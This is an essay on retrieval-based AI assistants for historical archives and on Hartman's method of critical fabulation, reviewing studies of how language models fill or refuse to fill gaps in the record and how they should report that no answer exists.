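Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, describe a typical system, which searches 500,000 passages from Swiss newspapers printed between 1762 and 2001. Before anyone asks a question, software reads the scans, a language model corrects recognition errors, and another model turns each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a list as well and calculates its distance from each passage:

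distance = 1 − (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

q is the question's list and p is the passage's. The product q · p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. |q| and |p| are the lengths of the arrows we get by treating each list as an arrow in space. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

A keyword search also ranks the passages by the words they share with the question. The software merges the two rankings, and a slower model reads the question alongside each of 50 candidate passages and scores the passage's relevance. A language model then writes an answer from the few highest-scoring passages.

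Searching by meaning can find a passage that shares no words with the question, while searching by keyword is better at finding names, provided the recognition software read them correctly. With ten passages per question, the Swiss system scored 54.7% for correctness using meaning alone, 56.2% using keywords alone and 61.4% using both. Rescoring the candidate passages and correcting the scanned text raised this to 65.9%. The correctness score combines another model's judgement of factual agreement with a measure of similarity to a reference answer, so it isn't the percentage of questions answered correctly.

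Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval greatly weakens the link between accuracy and the number of relevant documents in the training text. When they gave models the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding each answer, accuracy rose most on questions with few relevant training documents. The models then did better on rare subjects than on common ones, as people also did, probably because questions about rare subjects tend to be simpler once the background text is available.

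The researchers then replaced the perfect passage with three paragraphs from a keyword search. The models still scored higher than they had unaided at every level of frequency, and they no longer did badly on rare subjects. Accuracy still depended somewhat on a subject's frequency, because the search found the right paragraph slightly less often for subjects with few documents. Every answer was in Wikipedia, so the test could not include people missing from it.

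Historical collections are harder to search. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) uses 3,386 French documents from 1887, taken from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers. In earlier work on this collection, a standard search by meaning returned only 14.3% of the right documents in its top three results for questions involving both newspapers. In TRACE, a language model splits each question into parts, directs each part to one kind of source, and searches repeatedly. It accepts, rejects or sets aside each passage, and records a reason for each one it accepts.

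Over 1,752 questions, TRACE's first ten results included 85.6% of the right documents on average, compared with 73.4% for search by meaning and 64.3% for keywords. On questions that compared viewpoints across sources, the figures were 67.4%, 30.2% and 18.0%. Each question cost about two cents. When TRACE missed a document, it usually had either not found it (36.5% of misses) or found it and marked it irrelevant (36.8%), so better searching alone would not fix all the misses. The test covers a single year, and every question has at least one right document, so it doesn't measure how TRACE performs when there is nothing to find.

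### The gaps that retrieval inherits

Retrieval can bypass the filters that builders apply to training text, but it cannot recover anything lost before that filtering. For the invented groups A and B, it would narrow the gap only from 22:1 to 17:1.

Search design can also put small collections at a disadvantage. Bian and colleagues found that a single limit on the number of results for the whole collection pushed out documents from its smaller parts, so they set a separate limit for each part. Without separate limits, results from a national daily could easily crowd out a few issues of a union newsletter.

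Poor cataloguing also hides documents. The Swiss system discards passages whose attached dates, places and names don't fit the question, so a wrong date could make it discard the only relevant passage.

General chatbots cannot read many archives, because the archives charge for access or block AI traffic. Akselrad and Proctor's *INDRA* (2026) describes a research tool for the internal papers of tobacco, chemical and fossil-fuel companies, most of which were made public through lawsuits. Converting the largest collection, some 150 million pages, into a form that a model could use took six weeks of continuous processing. The companies' victims have no comparable archive, although the tool could help historians use the papers against the companies that wrote them.

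### Finding sources and writing history

Several archives, including those of the European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg, now offer assistants that combine retrieval with a chatbot. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, Finn and Khosrowi think these are promising as finding aids, because a question in ordinary language can bring together documents that share a theme but no keyword or catalogue tag. They worry that the assistants also interpret what they find, and that the websites do not separate searching from interpreting. The Parliament's page, for example, invites visitors to type a search and then enter a question, and its suggested questions have included "What was the Maastricht Treaty?"

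The answer to such a question draws on at most ten documents, which the software picks from 75,000 quality-checked files. The archive has about 1.5 million files, so 95% of them cannot affect the answer. A historian would choose sources by stated criteria, ask who made each one and why, and compare the result with other historians' work. The assistant omits most of these steps, and a user who gets a finished paragraph with references may not realise it. One person who commented on the launch welcomed a history that is "not intermediated, is not filtered, not opinionated", although archivists, scanning staff and software had all filtered it.

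Finn and Khosrowi's evidence about users consists mostly of online comments, which cannot show how common such misunderstandings are. They also accept that people misread archives long before chatbots existed, but argue that the assistants make more mistakes than human experts, are harder to question, and have a conversational format that makes the interpretation less noticeable.

They suggest that archives call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an "answer", list how many documents of each kind the software searched, and keep requests to locate sources separate from requests to explain the past. INDRA already does something similar. It tags claims that come from the model's training and claims that go beyond a literal reading of the documents, and a simple script checks every quotation against the scanned text. In preliminary tests, it fabricated less than Claude Sonnet 5 with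 the same documents.

### Hartman and the two girls on the *Recovery*

A search can't find a fact that nobody recorded. In *Venus in Two Acts* (2008), Saidiya Hartman, who writes about slavery and its aftermath, asks what an honest writer can do in that case. She discusses the 1792 London trial of John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, for the murder of two African girls. Witnesses described him flogging one of them for days. The other, whom the crew called Venus, came up only briefly while a lawyer questioned the ship's surgeon. The jury acquitted Kimber on both charges.

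Hartman had given Venus two sentences in an earlier book and wanted to write more. She imagined the girls as friends, one comforting the other, who was dying. She includes this scene in the essay, then takes it back, explaining that she had "feared what I might invent" and that the friendship would have consoled her and her readers but contradicted what she knew about slave ships. She decided to leave them as "two girls, alone", as she had found them.

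Hartman calls her method critical fabulation. In the study of narrative, a fabula is the basic series of events underlying a story. She rearranges those events, retells them from points of view that conflict with the official one, and uses the conditional to imagine what might have happened. She starts with archival research and a critical reading of the documents. Her main rule is narrative restraint, which she defines as "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". The writer must also respect what remains unintelligible, such as cries that nobody wrote down as words, and must not claim to give the enslaved a voice.

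Hartman doubts that this is enough. Her account depends on the same ledgers, logs and trial reports that reduced the girls to property, and she admits that it reproduces their omissions. She also asks, without settling the question, whether declining to invent a story merely upheld the historical profession's rules and left the girls forgotten.

### The critical confabulation experiment

Sui and colleagues named their study after Hartman's method and asked whether language models could do something like it on a large scale. Their source, the Black Writing and Thought Collection, includes letters, speeches, essays, interviews and trial transcripts. To make sure the models were guessing and not remembering, they discarded the 21% of documents whose sentences appeared often in OLMo-2's training text, along with folktales and other stories. The 156 little-known people in the study each appeared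 in at least three of the remaining documents.

OpenAI's o3 model compiled the timelines, and the researchers hid one event at a time. Three people checked 30 of the timelines and judged 98.3% of the events correct, but found that only two-thirds of the timelines included the most significant events in the person's life. The model that had to fill the gap saw the other events, the hidden event's date range and, in half of the trials, its type.

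A separate model scored how similar each guess was, as a story, to the hidden event. The researchers counted a guess as correct if its score passed a cut-off. One person had marked a sample of guesses as similar or different, and the researchers used the cut-off that best matched those marks for every model. Because the scoring emphasises the shape of a story over its subject matter, a guess might pass even if it named the wrong town or employer.

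The researchers tested 18 models with a plain prompt and six others, most of which encouraged invention. They used each of the seven prompts with and without the type of event, which made 14 versions of the test.

| Model | Plain prompt, no hint | Lowest of 14 scores | Highest of 14 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0% | 35.9% | 59.7% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 33.8% | 20.2% | 58.8% |
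| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 44.6% | 32.0% | 56.8% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion parameters | 44.9% | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.6% | 17.2% | 49.1% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 24.7% | 15.9% | 33.0% |

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the size of the model. The main results also lack a baseline, such as the score for an event copied from another person's timeline, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from guesses that would fit many people's lives.

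The models were most accurate on events that described a person's role, such as a job or an office (44.8%), and least accurate on thoughts, opinions and changes of mind (24.9%). Accuracy was 45.0% for events at the start of a timeline and 33.7% for those at the end. Accuracy was lower on longer timelines, even though they contained more evidence about the person.

Sui and colleagues propose a limited use for these guesses. A model could suggest several possible events that fit the surviving evidence, and a scholar would judge them instead of accepting a single version as the truth. They hope models will eventually also help find gaps that nobody has noticed, but in their experiment the model already had the position and date of each gap. They describe the work as preliminary, limited to one language and one cultural tradition, and still in need of ethical safeguards and a way to trace each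 claim to its source.

### When invention passes for evidence

Even in the best result, four guesses in ten were wrong, and in real use nobody would have the hidden event to check them against. The models did worst at inferring what people thought, which records of enslaved people often leave out. A researcher who relied on a model to fill that gap would be attributing opinions to people who can't object.

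The test also gives a model points only for filling the gap, which Hartman's main rule forbids. Under one prompt, Microsoft's Phi-4 often refused to invent an event. These refusals counted as failures, and its score fell from 44.2% to 4.9%.

Labels marking text as speculation can also get lost. Suppose three surviving records mention a woman, and a website publishes five possible versions of a missing year in her life. If other sites copy the versions without the explanation, and a crawler collects them, five of the eight documents about her in the next corpus will be invented. An invented page about a famous person would be one among thousands. Hartman's readers, by contrast, find the imagined friendship and her withdrawal of it in the same essay, and they know who is responsible for both.

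A ban on inference would go too far, though, since historians infer all the time. Trouillot's argument that Christophe built his palace to absorb a dead enemy is partly conjecture, but he sets out his evidence, and a reader can reject the conclusion. A model's guess could likewise be useful as a lead. If the guess is that a woman was teaching in Chicago in a year missing from her records, a researcher can look for the school's payroll. If no payroll turns up, the guess is unconfirmed and doesn't belong in her biography.

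### Three ways to give no answer

Sometimes the most accurate reply is that there is no answer, which can mean three different things. Hartman's essay has an example of each. Even the few words about Venus contradict each other. When the lawyer asked whether she was in the same state as the other girl, the surgeon replied, "Not that I know of." According to another printed report of the trial, she "too had the pox".

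| Reply | What it describes | What a model would need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not know" | The model and the documents in front of it | A reliable estimate of whether its own answer would be right | The name of Venus's ship, for a model without the trial reports |
| "No record survives" | The world's archives | A specialist's finding, or a list of the records that once existed and an account of what people have searched | The name she had before the crew called her Venus |
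| "The record is contested" | The surviving sources | At least two accounts, who made each, and whether one copied the other | Whether she was ill |

The first reply is the easiest to give, but it reveals the least about the past. INDRA gives it when the chosen documents don't identify a person. If they don't explain who Rosa Parks was, for example, the tool is supposed to answer "I don't know" instead of drawing on its training. That answer is correct about the documents, but it doesn't show whether records of Rosa Parks exist. Grigorian and Yaghoobian, who defend invention as a way of exploring Victorian thought, still warn that a model's "knowledge" and "ignorance" are metaphors for statistics.

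"No record survives" is a much stronger claim than a failed search can support. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an archive has a document about someone. If a search would find an existing document with probability r, the chance that one exists after the search fails is

0.5 × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × r)

With TRACE's rate of 0.856, the chance falls from 50% to about 13%. But if the archive has digitised only 5% of its files, and the document could be in any of them, r is 0.05 × 0.856, or 0.043, and the chance falls only to 49%. The honest reply is then that a search of the digitised 5% found nothing. Nobody has catalogued Malawi's government records from 1964 to 1990, so a researcher would learn almost nothing about them even by searching the whole catalogue.

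Tests of current models focus on the first reply. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on questions that have no answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that the benchmark includes six kinds of unanswerable question, including those whose answer nobody knows, those with a false premise, and those that are too vague. But the benchmark marks each question only as answerable or unanswerable, so a model gets no credit for explaining why a question can't be answered. HiST-LLM separates evidence from inference, but "nobody knows" is never a correct answer.

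Some of the difficulty seems to be in expressing uncertainty rather than detecting it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem can be solved but often fail to decline when it can't. Training might therefore make models better at admitting that they don't know an answer. It would help less with recognizing that no record survives, because a model can't detect from its own parameters what happened to an archive.

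Few tests have measured how systems built for archives handle unanswerable questions. The Swiss newspaper test included five among its 384 questions but gave no separate score for them. Getting all five wrong would lower the average by at most 1.3 points.

A better test could adapt the design of *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which makes solvable language puzzles unsolvable by deleting a single example. Researchers could ask a question about someone in an archive, remove the one document that answers it, and ask again. A good system would answer correctly the first time, and the second time say what it had searched without finding the answer. Researchers could then restore the document, add another that contradicts it, and check whether the system reports the disagreement or gives only one account.
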